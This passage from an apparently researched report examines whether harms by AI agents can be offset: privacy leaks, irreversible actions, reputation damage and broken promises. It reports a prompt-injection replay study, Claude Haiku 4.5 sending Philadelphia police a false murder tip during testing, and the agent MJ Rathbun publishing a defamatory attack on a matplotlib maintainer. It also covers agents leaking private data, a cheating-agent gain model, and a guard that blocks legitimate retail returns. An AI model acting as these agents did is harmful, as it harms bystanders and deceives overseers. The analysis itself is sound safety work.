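| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The figure for five runs cannot be lower than the figure for one, because a clean fifth run does not undo a leak in the second. The size of the increase, from 4 to 19 percentage points, is informative. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work, since Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made a test agent leak. They also tested agents working alone.

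*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between two agents, a setting closer to the heat-pump negotiation. Each agent held the personal memories of a different simulated user, and one contacted the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. The study measured what share of the facts that should have stayed private leaked. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, that share rose from about 1.6% over one turn to 4.9% over six. It hardly changed for a larger Qwen3 model and stayed below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. These small open models are much less capable than those in the AgentCIScope table, so the differences between them matter more than the percentages.

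Most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports a similar result for systems of several agents. Total leakage kept growing as the exchange went on, but most first-time disclosures came near the start, perhaps because the agents ran out of new things to reveal. The total still grows with each turn, only more slowly, much as it does under advanced composition.

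### When one disclosure prompts another

Even if two-way leaks had a common unit, offsetting would be a poor description of them, because a leak in one direction may make a leak in the other more likely. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 agents for 25 days. Each agent ran on a version of GPT-5 and held an invented person's private profile, with about 97 facts on topics such as health, money and work. The agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and 1.8% of these leaked something from a profile.

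Replies leaked private information 1.6% of the time after a clean reply and 12.8% of the time after a leaking one. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as social contagion, in which agents copy each other. Part of the difference may instead reflect where the replies were posted. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in some technical communities to over 16% in the one for introductions, where leaking replies would follow one another even if agents didn't influence each other. Telling agents not to reveal private information helped some models much more than others. In a separate test with posts that encouraged disclosure, the instruction cut the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

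Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, offer firmer evidence of cause and effect, although they studied simulated users and an assistant, not two firms' agents. They gave each of 300 simulated users 24 attributes from US census data and had each user talk to an assistant over 80 sessions. When the assistant could consult its memory, its replies often assumed a detail from earlier. Users confirmed the detail or did not object, and the assistant's notes then recorded it more firmly. The researchers then removed the assistant's mentions of certain attributes. Over ten sessions, the number of attributes that a model could newly infer from the notes fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. This was about twice the fall they had predicted from the effect of a mention on the user's next message, which suggests that each disclosure was leading to later ones.

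The experiment also shows why a correcting entry does not work for data as it does in bookkeeping. A user who tells the assistant that it is wrong about their health insurance reveals whether they are insured. Users who refused to discuss the subject were no safer, because uninsured users refused more often, and a refusal pushed the model's next guess towards "not covered". Prevention did work. When Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and most of the improvement in the assistant's answers remained.

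If the manufacturer's agent mentions the dialysis and the haulier's agent mentions the driver's treatment in response, a netting engine would record two opposite entries that sum to zero. But two people would have been harmed, and the first leak would have helped cause the second.

### Leaks that lose their force

Some leaks become harmless because the owner can replace what was leaked, not because another leak cancels them. If an agent reveals a password, its owner can change it, and the old one stops working. The same is true of payment card numbers and of the keys that programs use to log in to one another's services. Replacement ends the exposure from then on, but it does not undo anything an intruder has already read or bought. The manufacturer can change its password whether or not the haulier has leaked one too.

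Much of the information that agents leak most often is also the hardest to replace. Guo and colleagues found that agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details in their tasks, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. A bank can issue a new card, but nobody can replace a person's preferences, date of birth or medical history.

Other secrets lose their value over time. The haulier's free capacity for March is of little use to a rival in April, and a travel booking matters less once the trip is over. If both firms' secrets expire on the same day, neither exposure has cancelled the other, because each would have expired anyway. Old data can also keep some of its value. Three months of capacity figures might show a rival which weeks are always quiet.

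Deleting data reduces an exposure but does not end it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances, and Article 19 obliges the organisation to tell those it has passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the haulier erases the message about the dialysis, it can no longer use or leak that copy. Erasure does not remove copies the haulier has lost track of, make a dispatcher forget the message, or reverse decisions already based on it. If the two firms exchanged deletions, the householder and the driver would both benefit, but each would benefit from the deletion of their own data, not from the exchange.

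Machine unlearning addresses a different kind of copy, the traces that training data leaves in a model. It aims to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on that data. Retraining from scratch without the data is the most reliable method, but it takes a lot of computation. Methods that adjust the existing model take less but may leave traces. Even perfect unlearning cannot retract answers the model has already given or change copies that others have downloaded. An agent's message logs and memory files are stored outside the model, so someone has to delete them separately.

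Two duties to disclose can cancel if neither party has performed them yet. Suppose a manufacturer has promised a haulier its sales forecast for next year in return for the haulier's route data. Before either firm sends anything, they can release each other from these promises. Neither will be exposed, but neither will get the data it wanted. If the manufacturer's agent has already sent the forecast, only the haulier's duty remains, and cancelling it would leave the manufacturer worse off.

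## Which agent actions can be undone, and which can only be compensated?

In the heat-pump order, the haulier's agent cancelled the manufacturer's standing booking with a second haulier, who sold the space to someone else within the hour. If the manufacturer had objected in the first few minutes, the second haulier could have reversed the cancellation by reinstating the booking, which would have restored the earlier state. After the sale, the second haulier can at best offer compensation, a further act that makes up for part of the effect, such as space on another lorry, perhaps at a higher price. Some actions can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

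### Sagas

Database engineers worked with this distinction long before anyone built AI agents. A database normally applies either all of a transaction's changes or none of them. Until the transaction finishes, it can keep other users away from the data it needs, so a transaction that takes hours can hold up shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other users' transactions can run between steps.

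A saga can therefore fail after some of its steps have already taken effect. To deal with this, each step T has a compensating step C. If a saga completes two steps and fails at the third, the database runs:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating steps "amend a partial execution". This is a weaker guarantee than erasing the partial execution, because other users may have seen and used the results of T₁ and T₂ before the compensating steps run.

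A haulier's agent might plan a delivery as a saga, in which it hires a van, texts the households a date and reserves a loading bay. If no bay is free, the agent texts the households to ignore the date and then cancels the van. The saga has worked as designed, but one householder has already taken the day off work, and the hire firm, which has turned away another customer, charges a €40 cancellation fee.

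### Two trips across a warehouse

Netting makes some actions unnecessary. If two parties owe each other €100 and €70, one pays the other €30 and the €70 is never sent. Compensation is a second action, taken after the first has already happened.

Some physical acts can cancel in this way before anyone performs them. Suppose one agent tells a forklift driver to move a pallet from bay A to bay B, and another tells the driver to move it from B to A. Software that compares the two instructions before the driver starts can cancel both. If the driver has already made the first trip, a second trip returns the pallet to bay A. But the trips used time and fuel, and anyone who came to bay A for the pallet between them did not find it.

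The difference is clearer with deleted records. Suppose the manufacturer's agent mistakenly deletes 200 delivery records from the haulier's system, and the haulier's agent deletes 200 orders from the manufacturer's. A ledger of deletions would show a net figure of zero, although 400 records are missing. Neither firm's loss makes up for the other's, so each has to restore its own records from its own backup.

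The two deletions may even make each other worse. Trading partners often keep copies of the same documents, so the manufacturer could have replaced a deleted delivery note with the haulier's copy. If the agents deleted both copies, neither company can restore its own from the other's.

The firms may be able to claim their costs from each other. If restoring the records costs the manufacturer €3,000 and the haulier €2,000, and both accept the figures, the two claims net to €1,000. Paying that amount settles the claims, but someone still has to restore the records.

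*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides agents' actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither undone nor compensated for. It proves that compensation always has a cost that no planning algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. The proof follows directly from the paper's definitions, so it doesn't show how large the cost is.

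Their experiment gives a rough idea. Agents running DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, carried out simulated jobs such as planning an event. Partway through, the user made a request that contradicted something the agent had already done, such as changing an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| What the agent did | Average score | Completed steps discarded per run |
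|---|---|---|
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undid or compensated for everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Went back only to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict saved a great deal of work, but neither repair method did as well as the agents that had nothing to repair. Some of that gap may come from runs that reached their step limit rather than from lasting effects of the first action.

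### What an exact undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. Whoever is undoing the act can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

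The cancelled booking meets only the requirement for a record. The manufacturer knows what it had booked, but only the second haulier can reinstate the booking, and another customer has bought the space.

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to define five classes of action, each with a suggested rule for agents.

| Class | Possible recovery | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
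| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further act reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

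An action takes the class of its most serious effect. If an agent edits a private file and sends it to a customer in the same step, the action is R4, even if the edit is easy to reverse. Tools that the system does not recognise are R4 by default.

The registry that Waghmare and Sufi tested covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside software. It lists 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are irreversible at their broadest use, and fewer than one in six are restorable. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them.

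### How an undo can erase someone else's work

Even a successful restoration can erase later work. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it too, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight tests. Comparing and merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

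The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but it also erased the colleague's row. The deletion would have passed as a perfect undo in a test that checked only whether the earlier state had returned.

In Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code, an agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The command for going back one step removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

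Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor. A single label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some cases.

Undoing an action can therefore create a new exposure for someone who had no part in the original mistake. In the heat-pump order, the manufacturer might recover its booking by persuading the second haulier to take the lorry space back from its new customer, whose load would then be stranded.

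### Who can take back an email?

Researchers disagree most about messages. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberately sending content to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action's recoverability from 0 to 1 and gives 0 to any action with an external side effect.

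Each view suits a different kind of message. If an agent sends the wrong delivery date, a timely correction prevents most of the harm, because the harm comes from people believing the date. If an agent reveals that a householder is on dialysis, the harm comes from people knowing something true, so a correction would have to be a lie. The class of an email therefore depends on its content, which a label on the "send email" tool cannot capture.

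Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications. They rate a record change that happens to alert other people by how easily someone can change the record back. This exception is hard to reconcile with their requirement that no outsider has seen the new state, and they acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Fetching a web page can disclose data, because the page's address can contain it. An agent that requests a page whose address includes a householder's name has given that name to the site's owner. Zhai and colleagues class a fetch as having no effect. Because of this risk of disclosure, Waghmare and Sufi's software raises a fetch from its usual R0 to R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the deployer has approved the destination.

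They tested this rule on recordings of 2,158 earlier runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule, requiring approval for anything that changes data, would have paused 18.

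All 11 extra catches came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. With fetches counted as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the full rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule, so the extra protection added very few interruptions. The replay did not test whether people would have refused the bad requests, and someone who sees 1,904 prompts may stop reading them.

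### How reliable are the ratings?

The evidence that the 536 ratings are correct is weak. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, but only 75 of those ratings matched the registry. All but nine of Sufi's ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches, so even the matches do not independently confirm the registry.

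Where Sufi's ratings differ from the registry's, 67 are higher and six are lower. Of the 31 tools rated restorable (R1) in the registry, Sufi kept one at that rating and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible (R4). Of the 34 sampled tools that the registry lists as R4, 30 stayed there. If the review is right, the registry's R4 ratings are its most reliable and its R1 ratings its least reliable, so a deployer who let agents use R1 tools freely would be relying on the ratings most likely to be wrong.

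Kang and colleagues tested whether blocking hard-to-reverse actions helps agents do their jobs. Their system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action. An exact undo can score up to 1, while compensation loses points for leftovers such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so steps scoring 1, 0.9 and 0 give a score of 0, and the two recoverable steps do not make up for the unrecoverable one. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

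This improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. It helped four models with airline bookings but hurt five of the six in retail, where it blocked returns and exchanges because they have external side effects. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, and a return is itself a way to compensate for a bad purchase.

The gains on the airline tasks may not come from the analysis of reversibility, since a version of the system that refused almost every change did about as well there. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they do not show whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

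Most research on agents that keep memory or other records between sessions does not deal with undoing changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, of which 27 include some form of rollback and 269 address how agents retrieve stored information. Some of the 27 cover systems that only restore an agent's own memory or reverse a half-finished task, so even fewer cover undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Restoring the memory of the haulier's agent to yesterday's version would make it forget that it had cancelled the booking, but the booking would still be cancelled.

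A few systems do let users undo an agent's actions. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows which of an agent's completed steps it can reverse, which it can only compensate for and which are permanent. The interface restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model restored it in none of their eight trials, because they had no command for doing so.

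### Contracts, deadlines and machinery

Signing a contract is easiest to undo before anyone has acted on it. If the manufacturer's agent orders 500 compressors by mistake, the manufacturer and the supplier can release each other before either has delivered or paid anything. The release cancels duties before performance, so it resembles netting more than compensation. But the supplier has to agree, and once it has bought steel for the order, it will probably want payment for it.

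Courts can sometimes set a contract aside, for example when one side misled the other. But in English law, a seller may lose that remedy once an innocent third party has bought the goods. The rule protects the later buyer much as a careful merge protects a colleague's later edit.

When an agent misses a deadline, there is no action to undo, and the only remedy is for someone to grant more time. Suppose an agent fails to pay a fee and its deployer loses a European patent application. Article 122 of the European Patent Convention allows the patent office to restore the application if the deployer took all due care. But a competitor who started using the invention in good faith between the loss and the restoration may continue without paying. In a tender, an extension may be worthless because the buyer has already chosen another bidder.

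Waghmare and Sufi put changes to the physical world in class R3. A crane operator can put a load back where it was, and an engineer can remove a heat pump from the wrong house, though the work leaves holes in the wall and the right household waits another week for heating. If the crane has crushed someone's hand, moving the load back doesn't undo the injury. R3 describes how hard it is to return the machinery to its earlier position, not how much harm the movement did.

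### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent that files a report with a public authority can usually file a correction. How much the correction can repair depends on what people did with the report before the correction arrived, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates.

Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for tips. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the test instructions, which barred purchases, logins and "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms.

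Anthropic found the submission in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam, confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, and called the delay "unacceptable".

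Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents the company had identified, including this kind of form submission, as having had "minimal real-world impact". The known facts about the Philadelphia tip support that description, but the impact was small because the tip landed in spam, not because anyone withdrew it.

Telling the police that the tip was false had some value, because nobody reviewing the case later needs to treat it as a witness account, and the police can label or delete the record. But the correction could not recover the time staff spent tracing the submission, or shorten the 81 days in which a detective might have opened it. If a detective had opened it in July, the police might have questioned a passer-by, put off a genuine lead or given the victim's family false hope. Withdrawing the tip in October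 would have ended the search for a witness who did not exist, but it would not have undone any of those effects.

The police had also done nothing to Anthropic that could offset the false tip, and the family had no dealings with the company. A second false tip pointing the other way would only have given detectives two false leads.

Zhai and colleagues' approach would class the tip as compensable, because it was false and could be corrected. Waghmare and Sufi's would rate it R4, because the model deliberately sent it to an outsider. The stricter R4 rating is more useful before the act, since nobody could know then that the tip would end up in spam. A short holding period before submission would have given Anthropic a chance to stop the tip.

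### Refunds and pallets

Money is the clearest exception. If a supplier receives €500 by mistake and sends €500 back, the payer has lost only temporary use of the money and perhaps a bank fee. It does not matter that these are not the same euros. This is true even though Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, and the transfer itself may be final. The payer's remaining risk is that the supplier fails before it refunds the money.

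A refund can also compensate for something that nobody can undo. The haulier's €2,000 refund, which the manufacturer can deduct from its bill, compensates for goods that arrived late.

Interchangeable goods work in much the same way. If a builder's merchant receives 40 bags of cement that it did not order, it can return any 40 bags of the same type and age. European hauliers do this every day with standard wooden pallets. A driver who delivers 30 loaded pallets takes away 30 empty ones of the same standard, and the firms record any shortfalls and can net them.

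The exception no longer applies once the goods stop being interchangeable. A heat pump still in its box can be returned and sold to another customer, but one that has been installed for a winter is used, and the householder who returns it will not get the full price back.

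## Can damage to reputation or promises about behaviour be offset?

Damage to reputation and promises about behaviour are hard to offset because both are tied to particular parties. A reputation belongs to one party, and a promise to keep a secret is only worth having from someone who knows the secret. A standard pallet, by contrast, is worth the same whoever supplies it.

Suppose the manufacturer and the haulier fall out over the heat-pump order. The manufacturer's agent posts on a trade site that the haulier's drivers steal from customers, and the haulier's agent posts that the manufacturer's heat pumps catch fire. Both statements are false, and each costs its target €20,000 in orders. The two firms have lost €40,000 between them, even though subtracting one loss from the other gives zero. Most of that business goes to their competitors.

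Two equally damaging lies come closest to cancelling out when the firms are direct rivals and customers have to choose one of them, because each firm might keep its market share. Customers would still be choosing on false information, and some would hire a van instead. The firms may later be able to set off any damages they owe each other, but that would not change what customers believe.

### What a correction repairs

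Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied how people treat information they know has been withdrawn. They gave volunteers a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many volunteers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation, such as signs of arson.

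Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 such studies and found that corrections reduce the effect of false information but do not, on average, remove it. Corrections were less effective after a delay or when people had heard the false claim several times, and more effective when they came from whoever had made the claim. Thorson (2016) found that people who accepted that an accusation against a politician was false still thought less of that politician.

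The manufacturer and the haulier are therefore each best placed to repair the damage to the other. Both gain if they exchange retractions, but each retraction can repair only the damage from the lie it withdraws.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a rule that a human who understands the change must be involved. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then went through his past contributions, looked up personal information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

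The agent later apologised, in the original discussion and in another post. Shambaugh thought that a person who found the attack could ask him about it or read the discussion. He was more worried about other agents, such as an employer's software that might find the attack while reviewing his job application and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports Shambaugh's own estimate that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, especially where someone had linked to its post rather than his reply. The dispute then produced another false record. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that a news site withdrew its story about the case because AI had made up quotations in it.

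Many readers thought worse of the agent too, but that did not compensate Shambaugh. Its operator had even less at stake because he stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he neither started the post nor read it before publication. He left the agent running for six days after the attack, then apologised "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. Nobody has confirmed his account, though Shambaugh finds it believable.

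### Many agents, one model

Agents that run on the same model can become less trusted at the same time. In the clearing system that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, each agent has a private reliability record and each model has a public rating. Software that checks other agents' work starts with a level of trust that depends on the rating of the model it runs on. If that rating falls, every checker built on the model is trusted somewhat less, including those that have made no mistakes.

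If 40 hauliers use the same model and one haulier's agent invents a proof of delivery, customers may also doubt the other 39, because their agents could make the same mistake. A derivatives dealer can hold positions that cancel, because one party's loss on a contract is the other's gain. Here all 40 hauliers lose, and none holds a claim on another that could reduce the loss.

People who rate a model can also blame it for behaviour that has another cause. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies and gave the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. A poor rating for any one of those models would not have accounted for the file.

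### How a netted rating hides a fraud

Online marketplaces were netting good ratings against bad ones long before agents used them. *Mathematical Modeling of Insurance Mechanisms for E-commerce Systems* (2015) describes the usual rule, in which a new seller starts at zero, each good rating adds one, each bad rating subtracts one, and a neutral rating changes nothing.

Suppose a seller's agent makes 200 honest sales at €20 each, then takes €50,000 for goods it never sends. All 201 buyers leave an accurate rating.

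| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netted score | 200 − 1 | 199 |
| Share of good ratings | 200 ÷ 201 | 99.5% |
| Share of the money for which buyers received their goods | €4,000 ÷ €54,000 | 7.4% |

Bad ratings can be subtracted from good ones because each rating counts as one buyer's verdict, however much that buyer lost. The 200 satisfied customers also owe the cheated customer nothing, so their good ratings do not reduce the €50,000 loss.

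*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) calls this trick "value imbalance", and *ReputationPro* (2013) notes several reported cases. Building up the score can cost very little. *eBay users abuse auction site* (2007) reports that two researchers, Morgan and Brown, paid one cent for a guide to raising a feedback score to 100 within days by buying 100 nearly worthless items. The sellers of such items lost 29 cents on each sale after eBay's fees, which made sense only if they wanted the rating.

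Weighting each rating by the size of the sale would expose the fraud only after the buyer had lost the money. Before the fraud, the seller's record was spotless, but nothing in it showed how the seller would handle €50,000.

A good reputation can even make fraud more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation determines how much business customers entrust to it. The agent can earn a fee by working honestly, or take part of the money once and start again under a new identity. Leaving out the cost of doing good work and any deposit the agent must post, its immediate gain from cheating is:

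gain = (θ − f) × v − κ

Here v is the value entrusted to the agent, θ is the share it could steal, f is its fee as a share of v, and κ is the cost of starting again. If θ = 0.8, f = 0.05 and κ = €3,000, an agent entrusted with €2,000 would lose €1,500 by cheating, while one entrusted with €20,000 would gain €12,000.

The formula covers only one period. An agent that cheats also loses future fees, and both those fees and the amount it can steal grow with its reputation. Gatta and colleagues show that whether the lost fees outweigh the theft depends largely on how quickly the agent can win back business under a new identity. If it can do so within a week, the threat of a bad reputation does little to deter cheating.

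### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains, and its contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An earlier version of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, reports that the contracts now in use have neither rule. Anyone except the agent's owner or operator can submit almost any number, with labels they choose themselves.

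The registry does not net the entries it stores. If a client withdraws a rating, the contract marks the entry as revoked but keeps it. Anyone can attach a response to a complaint, such as proof of a refund, but the complaint remains on record. Entries offset each other only in the summary function, which averages the unrevoked ratings the caller selects.

That average may combine things that have no common unit. Xiong and colleagues found ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, all in the same field. Even the label "review" covered two different scales. One extreme entry can also move the average anywhere. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target of τ, an attacker submits:

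(n + 1) × τ − n × m

If an agent has four ratings averaging 60, a single entry of 210 (5 × 90 − 4 × 60) raises the average to 90. A single entry can also lower an average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Submitting an entry typically cost $0.0027 on the cheapest of the three blockchains.

Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated groups because their wallets shared a source of funds. This suggests coordination but does not prove it, since a platform that supplies wallets to its users could leave the same trail. Without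 the flagged reviewers, 87% of rated agents on Base, the blockchain with the most feedback of the three, would have had no feedback.

Most registered agents have no reputation to damage. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David looked only at Ethereum, up to June 2026, and found that about 95% of agents had no reviewers and that agents rarely rated one another.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, so that one false entry cannot ruin an honest agent's reputation. In the €50,000 example, this would remove the effect of the one rating that mattered. With 200 ratings of 100 and one of 0, the average is 99.5 but the median is 100. They also suggest weighting each rating by the payment behind it, which suits this case better because the seller's score would fall to 7.4.

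Another remedy is to limit how much a buyer's agent will pay on the basis of a reputation score. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent that turns a score straight into a payment decision puts no limit on what it could lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would replace the single score with signed credentials for particular kinds of work, and cap the value of transactions for agents that have earned little trust. The seller in the example could then have had an excellent record for €20 sales but no credential for a €50,000 sale.

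### Whose silence?

The manufacturer's agent in the heat-pump order promised not to use the haulier's capacity figures in bargaining with other hauliers. If it breaks that promise, the silence of a warehouse firm that has also seen the figures does not make up for the breach. A customer who needs oil can take it from any supplier, but the figures stay secret only if everyone who has seen them keeps them secret. This is one reason to treat such a promise like the obligations of a personal nature that UNIDROIT excludes from set-off.

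Suppose five firms know the figures and each has a 95% chance of keeping them secret, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a sixth equally reliable firm learns the figures, the chance falls to about 74%. Each additional firm makes a leak more likely, unlike an additional oil supplier, which reduces the risk of a shortage.

Two firms' confidentiality promises to each other do not cancel out, and neither do two leaks, because each promise or leak concerns different information.

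Promises not to bid can look more like opposite debts. One haulier agrees to stay out of a tender in the north, and its rival agrees to stay out of one in the south. Each gets what it wants, and the promises may be worth about the same. But the deal balances only because the loss falls on the buyers in both regions, who have one fewer bidder and probably pay more. Competition law in the EU and many other places prohibits such deals between rivals for that reason.

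### Promises that conflict

An agent that holds many conversations at once can easily make conflicting promises. Suppose the haulier's agent promises one manufacturer that the haulier will carry heat pumps for nobody else in the district during March. In a separate conversation, it makes the same promise to a second manufacturer. Each contract sets a €5,000 penalty for breach.

If the haulier works only for the first manufacturer, it breaks its promise to the second and owes €5,000. If it works for both, it breaks both promises and owes €10,000. The promises conflict, but they don't offset each other, because the haulier owes both and neither manufacturer owes it anything in return. In the four-firm example, both would go in the column for what a firm owes others, where the figures are added together.

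A third promise of exclusivity would raise the possible total to €15,000. The manufacturers may not know about one another, and confidentiality clauses might stop them from finding out. Each would then see only its own exposure to one broken promise, without knowing that the haulier became less likely to keep that promise each time it made another.

### When a deployer must answer for its agent's words

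A deployer usually cannot avoid responsibility for a promise by saying that its software made it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a claim about advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the website correctly stated that the airline gave no such reduction after the journey.

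Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another, so the correct page did not offset the chatbot's wrong answer. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise, and the tribunal's small-claims decisions do not bind other courts.

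In an earlier case, Quoine v B2C2 (2020), automated trading programs on both sides had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the trading platform, Quoine, reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held Quoine to its own terms, under which completed trades were irreversible. To decide whether a mistake excused the platform, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software. That test suits programs that follow fixed rules but is harder to apply to an agent that writes new wording for each promise.

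A later chatbot case, Walters v. OpenAI (2025), had the opposite outcome. A court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on the chatbot and lost money. A false statement or careless promise creates a legal claim only in some circumstances, so counting the false statements on each side would be a poor way to work out what the parties owe each other.

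### Release in place of netting

Two parties can still release each other from their promises, as the painter and the lawyer could, if each thinks the trade is worthwhile. The manufacturer might release the haulier from a promise of exclusivity if the haulier releases it from the promise about the capacity figures.

A clearing house could not calculate that decision for them. The haulier's exclusivity might be worth €50,000 to a manufacturer about to launch a product and nothing to one that has just stopped selling in the district. A netting engine that matched "one promise of exclusivity" against "one promise of confidentiality" and deleted both would be making a trade that neither firm had agreed to. An agent also needs authority to accept a release for its deployer, and permission to arrange deliveries may not include permission to give up a right.

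People outside the contract can sometimes block the release. Suppose the contract gives each householder the right to have the haulier take away their old boiler, and one householder has cancelled a skip, relying on that right. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the firms generally cannot then remove her right without her consent if the haulier knew of her reliance or should have expected it. The contract can provide otherwise.

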